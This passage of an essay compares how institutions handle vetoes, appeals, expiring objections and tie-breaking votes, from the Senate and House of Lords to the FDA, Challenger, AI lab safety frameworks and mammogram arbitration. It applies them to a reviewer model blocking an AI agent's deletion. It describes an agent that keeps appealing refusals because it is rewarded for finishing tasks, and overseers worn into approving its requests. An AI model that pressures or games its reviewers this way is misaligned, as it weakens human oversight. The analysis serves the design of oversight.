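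The majority would also bear some of the burden. Lee and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, have urged Thune to try something similar under the existing rules, by keeping the elections bill on the floor until its opponents run out of speeches. Each senator can speak only twice on one question in a "legislative day", which lasts until the Senate formally adjourns and can stretch over weeks. The 44 Republicans of 2027 would have 88 speeches. At three hours each, that is 11 days of round-the-clock debate, and each new amendment would entitle every one of them to two more. They could also keep asking whether a quorum of 51 senators was present, so the majority would have to keep most of its members near the chamber, while the minority would need only one speaker at a time.

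Thune refused, arguing that nobody had passed a bill this way in modern times. However, Legislative Procedure's *Data Shows Senate Hasn’t Always Relied on Cloture to Pass Legislation* reports that between 1917 and 1962 the Senate ended debate by cloture only five times and still created Social Security and funded the Marshall Plan. This shows that a Senate can legislate without cloture, but it is weak evidence that exhaustion would work now, because those bills did not face a minority as united as today's.

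### Objections that weaken with time

A talking filibuster ends when the objectors tire. Some institutions instead set a time limit, so that an objection blocks an action at first but later loses some or all of its force. An expiry date lets the action go ahead, whereas a denial limit halts an AI agent.

The UK Parliament has the best-known example of a veto that expires. Until 1911 the unelected House of Lords could veto any bill from the elected House of Commons. The Parliament Act 1911 reduced that veto to a power of delay for most bills. The Commons could enact a bill without the Lords' consent by passing it in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Lords could delay a bill dealing only with taxes or spending for just one month. They accepted the loss of their power because the King had promised the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, that he would appoint enough new members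 to outvote them. The Parliament Act 1949 shortened the wait to two sessions and one year.

By 2004 Parliament had passed only seven acts over the Lords' objection, among them the ban on hunting foxes with dogs. There may be so few because a year's delay is usually enough to bring about a compromise, or because the Lords rarely persist when they know they will lose. The power to delay is stronger towards the end of a parliament, because the government may lose the election before the year is up.

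One of the seven was the 1949 act. The Commons used the 1911 procedure to shorten the delay that the Lords could impose under it, much as the US Senate's majority uses appeals to get around its own threshold. Supporters of hunting argued in court that the 1949 act was invalid, and in 2005 the country's highest court ruled against them. But the 1911 act had left the Lords one absolute veto, over bills to extend a parliament beyond five years, and several of the judges thought that the Commons could not get around it by first using the procedure to remove that veto.

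In an English jury, a single juror's veto can expire within hours. The twelve jurors must first try to reach a unanimous verdict, so one juror can block either a conviction or an acquittal. Since 1967 a judge has been able to accept a majority of ten to two, but only after the jury has had a reasonable time given the complexity of the case, and at least two hours. Parliament made the change partly because criminals had bribed or threatened single jurors. Three objectors can still prevent a verdict however long the jury sits. The judge tells jurors at the start to aim for unanimity and decides when to relax the requirement, so a majority can't just wait for a known deadline.

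Electing a pope requires the votes of two-thirds of the cardinals taking part. Between 1996 and 2007, a rule introduced by John Paul II let an absolute majority of the cardinals lower that threshold to an absolute majority after about 33 unsuccessful ballots over nearly two weeks. The rule was meant to prevent an endless election, but critics pointed out that, because the cardinals knew when the threshold could drop, a group with just over half the votes could refuse every compromise and wait.

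The only election under that rule took place in 2005, with 115 cardinals. A winner needed 77 votes, so 39 cardinals could block a candidate. According to an anonymous cardinal's diary, which an Italian journal published later that year, Joseph Ratzinger had 65 votes on the second ballot, more than half, and 72 on the third, when Jorge Bergoglio had 40. Bergoglio's supporters could have kept blocking Ratzinger under the two-thirds rule, but only until about the 33rd ballot. Ratzinger won on the fourth. If the diary is accurate, the expiry date may have weakened the minority's position, though Ratzinger was gaining votes anyway and the election took only two days. As Pope Benedict XVI, Ratzinger withdrew the provision in 2007. Now, after the same number of ballots, the cardinals choose between the two leading candidates, who may not vote, and the winner still needs two-thirds.

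### When does a majority wait the minority out?

The economist Maksymilian Kwiek analysed this kind of contest in *Conclave* (2014). In his model, a committee votes repeatedly on two options until one reaches the required supermajority, and each round of delay leaves the members worse off. Members differ in how strongly they prefer their option, and so in how long they would hold out for it.

Suppose members 1 to 5 of a nine-member committee prefer option A and would hold out for 12, 10, 8, 6 and 1 days respectively. Members 6 to 9 prefer option B and would hold out for 3, 4, 11 and 14 days. If eight votes are needed, any two members can block a decision. A's two most determined supporters, members 1 and 2, can block B for 10 days, until member 2 gives in. Members 8 and 9 can block A for 11 days. B therefore wins, though most of the committee prefers A.

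| Votes needed | A loses its power to block after | B loses its power to block after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It has a majority at once | It cannot block | A |
| 6 | 6 days | 3 days | A |
| 7 | 8 days | 4 days | A |
| 8 | 10 days | 11 days | B |
| 9 | 12 days | 14 days | B |

If everyone knows how long each side will hold out, the side that would give in first has no reason to endure the delay and gives in at once. Long deadlocks happen because members are unsure how determined the others are. As the threshold rises, the decision passes from the median member to people with stronger views. Kwiek does not think this is entirely bad, because a simple majority vote does not reflect how much people care, and a minority that cares a great deal may have the better claim.

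A majority can wait out a minority if the higher threshold expires before the majority's own members lose patience. Suppose that eight votes are needed but the threshold falls to five after a week. Member 2, who would hold out for 10 days, now has to last only seven, and A wins. Members 8 and 9 can foresee this, so they have little reason to hold out at all, and the threshold of eight has little effect even on the first day. If the threshold falls only after 20 days, member 2 gives in on the tenth day and B still wins. Critics of the 1996 rule for papal elections feared that a majority would wait out the minority, since two weeks is a short wait to get the pope it wanted.

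The model assumes that delay hurts both sides, which is usually untrue of a bill in the Senate, because its opponents are content for debate to last forever. The government shutdown of 2025 was an exception. From October 1 to November 4, the Senate held 12 cloture votes on whether to take up the same bill to fund the government. Each time, between 49 and 55 senators supported it, more than opposed it, but the vote fell short of the required 60. On November 9, the 40th day of the shutdown, cloture succeeded by 60 to 40 after several members of the Democratic caucus switched sides in return for a promised vote on health insurance subsidies. That vote was held on December 11 and also fell short of 60.

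Whether an objection should expire depends largely on what can happen while it lasts. A year's delay gives the Lords time to persuade the public and the Commons time to reconsider, and Parliament can repeal a bad law afterwards. The deletion on the shared server is different because nobody can reverse it. If the agent tells every team which files it proposes to delete, and nobody claims them in the 30 days before the objection lapses, that is some evidence that the files aren't needed. If nobody has told the teams, waiting 30 days doesn't make the deletion any safer.

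## Who should hear an appeal against a veto, and how far should they defer to it?

After thirty days without a reply, people may still not know whose files are on the server, but the administrator could open one and find out. An appeal replaces the panel's count of votes with her judgement, so the reviewer's protection depends on how wrong a veto must be before she overturns it. Lawyers call this the standard of review, and it protects the reviewer in an appeal as the override threshold does in a vote.

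### Three standards

American appeal courts mostly use three standards of review. Under fresh review, which lawyers call *de novo*, the court decides the question as if nobody had ruled on it. Under the clear error standard, judges who would have decided differently must still let the ruling stand unless the whole record leaves them firmly convinced that it was a mistake. Under the abuse of discretion standard, the court intervenes only if the first judge's decision fell outside the range of acceptable choices or rested on a legal mistake.

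The standard of review depends mainly on who was better placed to decide. A trial judge has watched the witnesses, so appeal courts review findings of fact for clear error. They can read a statute as well as the judge can, so they decide its meaning afresh. Running a trial involves many small choices with no single right answer, so appeal courts review those for abuse of discretion.

The blocked deletion raises a question of each kind. The administrator can read the user's instruction as well as the reviewing model can, so she has no reason to defer to it about whether the instruction covered other teams' files. Who owns the files is a question of fact. She might defer on that if the model had checked, but a model that can't see the results of the agent's commands has less information than she does. If the company has left it to the model to decide how cautious to be about permanent deletions,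 she should probably accept any sensible decision, even one stricter than her own.

### What deference was worth to US agencies

From 1984 to 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required American courts to uphold a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as the reading was reasonable. If the statute was clear, judges simply applied it. Under *Skidmore*, an older and less deferential standard, judges gave the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

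*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeal courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in opinions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71% of them. Agencies won 77.3% of the time under the *Chevron* standard, 56.0% under the less deferential *Skidmore* standard and 38.5% when the courts gave no deference.

The figures don't show that deference doubled an agency's chances, because the judges chose which standard to apply. A judge who already agreed with the agency could call the statute unclear and defer, while one who disagreed could call it clear and rule against the agency. If every judge did this, deference would change no outcomes, but agencies would still win far more often under it. According to a second review in Jotwell, agencies won 39% of the time when judges stopped at the first step, about the same as under fresh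 review. The whole advantage came from the second step, where agencies won about 94% of the time, and judges reached that step only by deciding that the statute was unclear.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Walker had earlier surveyed 128 officials who draft federal rules, and according to Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?*, some said their agency interpreted statutes more aggressively when it expected *Chevron* deference. If so, the readings that courts reviewed under *Chevron* were bolder on average, and agencies would have won even more often had they stayed cautious. The gap between the standards is real, but it does not measure the effect of deference.

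In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's view can still persuade them, much as under *Skidmore*. The Court did not overturn earlier rulings that had relied on *Chevron*. Courts still defer to agencies' findings of fact, which fits the older idea that they should defer to those who know more about the question.

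### Appeals work if the right people bring them

An institution that wants fewer mistaken vetoes could spend more on its reviewers. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that a legal system may have reason to spend the money on appeals instead, because people who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong. If those with good grounds are more likely to appeal, the higher court hears only a small share of the cases, and that share contains most of the mistakes.

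Suppose a reviewer blocks 1,000 actions, 100 of which were sound, and that the appeal body lifts 80% of the false blocks it hears and 10% of the justified ones. If approval is worth $100 to a proposer, an appeal is worth $80 on average to someone whose action was wrongly blocked and $10 to someone whose action was rightly blocked. With a $50 appeal fee, only the first group appeals. The body hears 100 cases, corrects 80 false blocks and lets no harmful action through.

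If appeals are free, all 1,000 proposers appeal. The body still corrects 80 false blocks, but it also lifts 90 justified vetoes and hears ten times as many cases. The appeals now do more harm than good if a missed harm is at least as bad as a false block.

An AI agent is close to this case. It loses nothing by asking again, and its training rewards finishing the task, so it has no reason to accept a refusal that it might reverse. A person hearing its appeals would soon be in the same position as the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. The agent may also lack the private knowledge that Shavell's argument relies on. A litigant usually knows whether the contract was signed, but an agent that guessed the old files were rubbish knows no more about them after the refusal than before.

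One weakness of fees is that proposers differ in what they stand to gain. Someone for whom a harmful action is worth $1,000 can expect $100 from an appeal and will willingly pay a $50 fee. Refunding the fee to those who win helps a good deal, because people with bad cases usually lose. In the example, a refund widens the range of fees that separate the two groups from $10–$80 to about $12–$400, and a $150 fee then also deters the person with $1,000 at stake.

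An agent has no money to lose, but its designers can limit how many appeals it gets. Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball has let players ask a camera system to check an umpire's ball or strike call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. In a trial during spring training in 2025, a little over half of the challenges succeeded, although umpires get more than nine in ten ball and strike calls right. Players were evidently saving their challenges for calls they had good reason to doubt. The umpire's call gets no deference on appeal, and needs none, because the camera system tracks pitches more accurately.

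How well a limit works depends on how well the proposer can tell a false block from a justified one. In every case in the table, the same reviewer has blocked the same 1,000 actions.

| Who appeals | Cases heard | False blocks corrected | Justified vetoes lifted by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at no cost | 1,000 | 80 | 90 |
| 100 proposers who know they were wrongly blocked | 100 | 80 | 0 |
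| 100 proposers, half of them wrongly blocked | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| 100 proposers picked at random | 100 | 8 | 9 |

Even in the last row, where the proposers know nothing, the limit keeps the damage small. But it can't make their appeals useful, so a limit works best alongside a rule that an appeal must include new information.

Schwartz's *A Comment on the Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* argues that Shavell's theory has a difficulty because it assumes that only people with legitimate grounds appeal. In Shavell's model, the higher court looks only at what happened at the first trial and infers nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. But if only people who were wrongly refused appeal, a judge who noticed this could reverse every decision without reading the file, and then everyone would appeal. Courts are fairly safe from this because they have to justify each reversal from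 the record. An administrator doesn't have to, and after finding the agent right nine times in a row may well grant the tenth appeal without checking it.

The possibility of appeal may also improve decisions that are never appealed. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that adjudicators who can foresee an appeal will decide well enough to prevent it, so the appeals process costs little to run. Other economists have modelled the opposite effect, in which the first judges take less care because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

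### Eteplirsen

In September 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, against the advice of the scientists who had reviewed it. Boys with the disease lack dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and most die young. The drug is meant to restore some of it. BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction* recounts that Sarepta, the drug's maker, had little evidence that patients did better, and that the main trial had only 12 patients. But the FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if a laboratory measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure for eteplirsen was dystrophin, and treated patients averaged less than 1% of the normal level.

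An outside advisory committee voted narrowly in April that the evidence was insufficient. The reviewers agreed. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, five FDA offices held that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective at the dose studied. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that she rejected the idea that dystrophin had to reach 10% of normal and relied on tests showing that dystrophin had increased in some patients.

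Ellis Unger, one of the overruled officials, then appealed through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes, an unusual case of a reviewer challenging an override. Unger (2016), *Agency Scientific Dispute*, set out the case against Woodcock's decision in 27 pages. The appeal went first to a board chaired by the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, whose memo, Borio (2016), *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, sided with Unger on the science. Members of the board also worried about Woodcock's attention to Sarepta's finances, according to BioPharma Dive, because she had warned that the company might run short of money without an approval.

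Commissioner Robert Califf made the final decision, and he deferred to Woodcock. He found that she had not given in to pressure from patients or the press, and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. He also said he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved, and Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath* adds that he did not want a political appointee interfering in a drug approval. In the same memo, however, he called for a published 2013 study of the drug to be corrected or retracted because of its scientific deficiencies.

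Most of Califf's reasons for staying out would have supported the reviewers equally well, since they also had the technical expertise and were career staff. He deferred to the most recent decision, which was itself an override, and gave no deference to the five offices below it. In his defence, the law gave the decision to Woodcock's centre, and how much dystrophin is "reasonably likely" to help a patient is a matter of judgement on which scientists could differ. He applied roughly an abuse of discretion standard, which is defensible, but the drug might well have failed under fresh review.

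The FDA required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm that eteplirsen benefits patients, and the company missed the 2021 deadline for the results by years. European regulators refused to authorise the drug in 2018. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that a placebo-controlled trial of two related drugs had missed its main goal. Those drugs work in the same way on other mutations and won approval on the same kind of evidence. This doesn't prove that eteplirsen does nothing, but the reviewers' doubts look better founded now than they did in 2016.

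### Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. They recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted the agency to wait until April.

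Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for a few minutes. Four of them decided without the engineers, after a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe, but the engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. This unannounced change amounted to a new standard of review, under which a doubt that would usually have stopped a launch was no longer enough.

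A better appeal was possible. The engineers had argued mainly from flights with damaged seals, which seemed to show no clear link with temperature because one had happened on a warm day. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Someone with time to ask for the full record could have seen this. But the officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the dispute, because NASA's managers at the next level down treated it as closed. The only people who heard the engineers' case had a schedule to meet and a large customer to please.

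### How unusual are overrides like these?

Both cases are famous because they went badly, or seemed to, and cases where a manager rightly overruled a reviewer are rarely investigated. The FDA offers a fairer sample because its advisory committees vote in public. Daval and colleagues examined votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency approved 97% of new drugs after a positive vote and about a third after a negative one. Some of the approvals after negative votes came after the company had supplied more data, so not all of them were strictly overrides. Even so, the agency fairly routinely approves drugs after a negative vote. The committees have no veto, however, and the agency's staff see more data than they do.

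The eteplirsen decision was unusual because Woodcock overruled the agency's own reviewers as well. We would need to follow up every such case, not just two or three notorious drugs, to know whether superiors at the FDA usually make better decisions than their reviewers. Advisers also err in a drug's favour. In 2022 a committee voted seven to two for a drug to treat the nerve disease ALS, and its maker withdrew it in 2024 after a larger trial found no benefit.

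Good outcomes can also mislead, as NASA's record shows. In July 1985 a NASA manager made the damaged seals a formal bar to launch, then waived it for every later flight. Six of those flights returned safely, which must have made the seventh waiver easier to sign. For the same reason, the share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of the reviewer's judgment.

### An appeal body that needs five votes

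Some appeals end in a vote. The US Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from carrying out a project if government biologists conclude that it would threaten a species with extinction and nobody can find a safer version. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad", which can vote to exempt a project from the act.

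Six of the committee's seven votes belong to senior federal officials, including the interior secretary, who chairs it, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The affected state has the seventh. An exemption needs five votes, so any three members can block one. The members must also find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course of action that would protect the species, and that the project matters to at least a whole region. A supermajority requirement and a demanding standard of review therefore both protect the biologists' veto.

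For decades the committee hardly met. In 1979 it allowed a dam in Wyoming, with conditions, and unanimously refused the one in Tennessee, which Congress then exempted by law. In 1992 it exempted 13 of 44 timber sales in Oregon that threatened the northern spotted owl, but the government later dropped the request.

That changed when President Trump ordered the committee in January 2025 to meet at least every three months. According to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026), the committee has since overruled protections under the act. The exemption, granted in March 2026, covered oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico, where one of the world's rarest whales lives. The committee did not have to make its usual findings, because the act requires it to grant an exemption if the secretary of defense finds that national security requires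 one.

Even without that clause, five votes may be a weaker barrier than it looks. The president appoints all six federal members and can dismiss them, so a president who badly wants an exemption probably starts with six votes. A threshold protects a reviewer only if some voters are free to disagree. Here the members' positions are close together, so raising the threshold from four to five barely moves the override pivot.

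### Who can overrule the safety reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic?

AI companies face the same choice when their own staff judge a new model too dangerous to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each major model and recommends whether to deploy it. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms.

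The group can therefore advise but not veto. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports. But the board must act on its own initiative, and the framework sets no standard for when it should step in. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 refers to the same rules for decisions on deployment.

They may not last much longer. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest capability level. In August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the document and keeping its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness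 team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the reviewing team in July, which the company denies.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's experts write a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, then decide whether the report is adequate and what to do about the model. The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, so if both must agree, the officer holds something close to a veto over the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that represents the public interest in the company's governance, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

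A company can concede that AI is dangerous across the industry and still go ahead because its own model adds little to the risk that rivals already create. If this argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision, a different rule applies, and the board and the trust must both approve the report. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards on similar grounds if a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing this, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, but no additional person or body gains the power to reject the argument.

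| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Where the board comes in | It may reverse a decision | It must approve if the argument rests largely on rivals' risks, as must the trust |
| Who changes the rules | Leadership, after the group's advice | The board, after consulting the trust |

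Anthropic's extra approval is the stronger safeguard on paper, because it has to come before the company goes ahead. Its weak point is that it is needed only if the comparison with rivals played a "major role", and the policy leaves judgement calls about its own interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would then need approval. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, argues that the reports have a different benefit, because they let the company publicly signal that the industry's risks are too high even while it proceeds.

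Anthropic also uses external reviewers. The trust approves the reviewers and can request a review, powers it received in April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy. A review is required if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion, but they cannot block the company's decisions.

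In the first test of this arrangement, the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models, though it had just written that its newest model probably did not qualify. It is therefore unclear whether the duty to seek a review now applies, since the policy ties that duty to a particular model. Zinner adds that some of the forecasts behind the determination remain secret, so outsiders can't check it.

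OpenAI took a related step in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including METR, that will evaluate its models and monitoring systems from inside the company. At both companies, the outsiders may well know enough to hear an appeal, and they have fewer reasons than a chief executive to want a particular answer. But the power to decide stays with people who answer for the launch schedule, as it did at Thiokol. If the outsiders publish an objection, it is hard to keep from the people at the top, an advantage the engineers of 1986 lacked.

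## What does a tie-breaking vote add?

An appeal goes to someone with more authority than the reviewer, while a tie-breaker needs only a vote. If a proposer wants an action and a reviewer with a veto objects, the one-to-one tie blocks the action. If a third voter joins and two votes out of three decide, the votes can fall in eight ways.

| Proposer | Reviewer | Third voter | Result | Does the third vote matter? |
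|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Goes ahead | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Goes ahead | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Goes ahead | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Blocked | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Goes ahead | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Blocked | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Blocked | No |
| No | No | No | Blocked | No |

When the proposer and the reviewer disagree, the third voter alone decides the result, although it looks as if a panel of three has voted. In practice a proposer votes for its own proposal, so only the top four patterns occur unless the first two voters are both reviewers.

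A tie-breaking vote is therefore an appeal without deference, because the third voter may trust the reviewer but doesn't have to. If the third voter on the server is a model that would approve one in five of the harmful deletions the reviewer stops, the reviewer's catch rate falls by a fifth.

Adding a tie-breaking vote to a reviewer's veto changes the result in only one case. When the proposer votes yes and the reviewer votes no, the proposal now goes ahead if the tie-breaker votes yes. The tie-breaker can therefore remove a block but never create one. If the tie-breaker alone notices a danger, the other two outvote her.

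### Three designs

A chair with a casting vote presides over a group and votes only when the others tie. On a standing panel with an odd number of members, everyone votes on every case, so ties can occur only if somebody is absent or abstains. An arbitrator votes only after the first two voters have disagreed.

The designs differ in who decides. On a panel of five independent reviewers, the deciding vote belongs to different members in different cases, so a proposer can't be sure whom to win over, whereas on a panel of the proposer, the reviewer and one other, it always belongs to the third member. An arbitrator can spend longer on each case because she sees only the disputes, but she already knows that two others disagreed. A chair usually owes the group some impartiality, and institutions have interpreted that duty very differently.

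### The Speaker and the vice president

The Speaker of the UK House of Commons gives up party politics on taking office and votes only to break a tie. By convention, the Speaker does not vote on the merits of the question. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker’s vote*, the Speaker should vote for further discussion where possible, and should otherwise avoid creating a majority that does not exist among the members.

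The same reasoning leads the Speaker to vote against amendments. After ties in July 1974, people said that Speaker Selwyn Lloyd and a deputy had sided with the government. Lloyd replied (Hansard, 1974) that they had voted for the bill as it came from committee and would have opposed government amendments too. A change needed "a substantive majority and not a casting vote".

The convention sometimes requires a yes vote. In 2012 the Canadian Speaker, Andrew Scheer, voted for a cyberbullying bill at second reading, an early stage at which a no vote would have ended the debate. The House of Commons of Canada records that he cited tradition.

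On April 3, 2019, British MPs split 310 to 310 on whether to hold another day of votes on alternatives for leaving the European Union. Speaker John Bercow voted no, on the principle that important decisions should need a majority, as City AM's *Speaker John Bercow delivers casting vote in historic tie* reported. One could argue that a motion for more debate deserved a yes, so the convention leaves some room for judgement. It can also delay change for years. The Independent's *The House of Commons is so divided on Brexit* describes a 201 to 201 tie in January 1980 on letting television cameras into the chamber. The deputy speaker voted no, and the cameras did not arrive until 1989.

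If tied proposals already fail, a Speaker who follows the convention adds almost nothing except the ability to keep a question open for more discussion. This is deliberate, because MPs can accept a chair whose vote doesn't depend on which party proposed the motion. On the server question, such a chair would uphold the block unless there was something left to discuss. For example, if nobody had yet asked the other teams about the files, she would keep the proposal open until someone did.

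The U.S. Constitution lets the vice president vote when the Senate is evenly divided but does not specify which way to vote. Vice presidents usually vote with their party. On July 1, 2025, three Republicans joined every Democrat in opposing President Trump's main tax and spending bill, and Vice President J.D. Vance broke the 50–50 tie in its favour, according to Ballotpedia's *Vice President J.D. Vance casts fifth tie-breaking vote* (2025). A tied bill fails without the vice president's vote, so a vice president who opposes it does not need to vote.

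Ballotpedia's *Tie-breaking votes cast by vice presidents in the Senate* counted 309 tie-breaking votes by 38 vice presidents up to January 21, 2026. Kamala Harris cast the most, 33 in four years, and JD Vance had cast eight. Cohen, Giroux and Rozen, in *Harris Nears Record for Tie-Breaking Votes as Vice President*, linked her total to a narrowly divided Senate and growing partisanship.

In effect, the casting vote gives the vice president's party one extra seat. It settles ties, and the person settling them has won a national election, but it does not protect the side that objects. A tie-breaker who shares the proposer's interest, such as a second model trained to finish the same task, would resemble a vice president rather than a Speaker, and so would not protect the objector either.

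### Two readers and an arbitrator

Breast screening offers the best measurements of what a third voter does, because patients' later health shows who was right. In the UK, two trained readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether the woman needs more tests. A reader's flag works like a veto on giving her the all-clear. If one flag is enough to recall her, the veto is absolute. Under arbitration, a third reader or a panel looks again and can dismiss the flag. In this setting, a false block is the recall of a healthy woman, and a missed harm is an undetected cancer.

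Many of the cancers found at screening are in women about whom the two readers disagree. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 examinations in Norway, where radiologists confer over flagged images. Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, 697 were in women whom only one reader had flagged, so requiring both readers to agree would have missed nearly a quarter. The radiologists also made mistakes when they conferred. Of another 911 cancers found between screening rounds, 117 were in women whom a reader had flagged and the conference had cleared.

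*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared both rules on the same women. The study used 45,602 past screenings from two London centres, with more than three years of follow-up, and 22 readers arbitrated in pairs. In one arm, the first two opinions came from the original human readers. In the other, a Google AI model replaced the second reader. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers per 1,000 women.

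| First two readers | Cancers flagged, if either reader can recall | Women recalled, if either reader can recall | Cancers flagged, after arbitration | Women recalled, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 8.8 | 95 | 7.6 | 42 |
| One person and the AI | 10.4 | 126 | 7.8 | 39 |

Arbitration cut recalls by more than half with two people and by about two-thirds with the AI. Without it, there would be roughly 43 more recalls for each extra cancer flagged by two people and 34 for each one flagged with the AI's help, compared with five or six recalls per cancer under arbitration. Even these ratios make dropping arbitration look better than it is, because about half of the 723 cancers were found only after the screening, and a recall might not have found them at the time.

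The AI flagged more of these later cancers than people did, but the arbitrators rejected most of those flags. They rejected 93 correct flags in all, 13 for cancers found at the original screening and 80 for cancers found later. The reported percentages imply that the AI flagged about 105 of the later cancers, so the arbitrators rejected about three in four of these early warnings. They rejected a similar share of its false flags (2,307 of 3,124, or 74%), which suggests that they could barely tell early warnings from false ones.

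The AI was partly at fault. Reviewers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of those 84. It also gave no explanation or score for its marks and did not use earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators often relied on.

Arbitrators may also trust a colleague more than a machine. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women, in which radiologists conferred over images flagged by either of two radiologists or by an AI. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. Of the women flagged only by the AI, they recalled 4.6%, of whom 22% had cancer. That is about five cancers per 1,000 women flagged by only one radiologist and ten per 1,000 flagged only by the AI. Even if a voting rule gives neither side deference, the voter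 may still defer to someone she knows. Another possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the AI's cases showed signs that radiologists find harder to see.

### A third reader who can object

An AI can also work alongside two human readers instead of replacing one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women in Germany. If either radiologist or the software flagged the images, they went to a panel of three people. The software's flags raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838.

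Only the software had flagged those ten extra cancers. If the three readers had voted, two all-clears would have outvoted one flag each time, and all ten women would have gone home undiagnosed. The software helped because its flag could make people look again. A tie-breaker cannot do that when the first two voters agree.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, let an AI object after the human readers had finished. Among 10,889 women in Scotland, it asked for another look at 1,345 whom routine reading had cleared. Human arbiters recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, including four in women whose images had already been through arbitration once. Most of the extra reviews took less than 30 seconds, so the objections were cheap to hear, though the arbiters recalled fewer than 1% of the women whose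 images they looked at that briefly.

### When to call the third voter

Suppose the first two voters examine 1,000 cases and disagree on 5% of them, or 50. Suppose also that one case in ten has high stakes, and that the voters disagree just as often on those. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) uses a planning figure of one minute for an ordinary reading in Norway, and this example does the same. An arbitration takes five times as long, as Warren and colleagues assume.

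| When the third voter votes | Cases she reads | Her time | Disputes left to a default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 1,000 minutes | 0 |
| Only on a split | 50 | 250 minutes | 0 |
| Only on a split with high stakes | 5 | 25 minutes | 45 |

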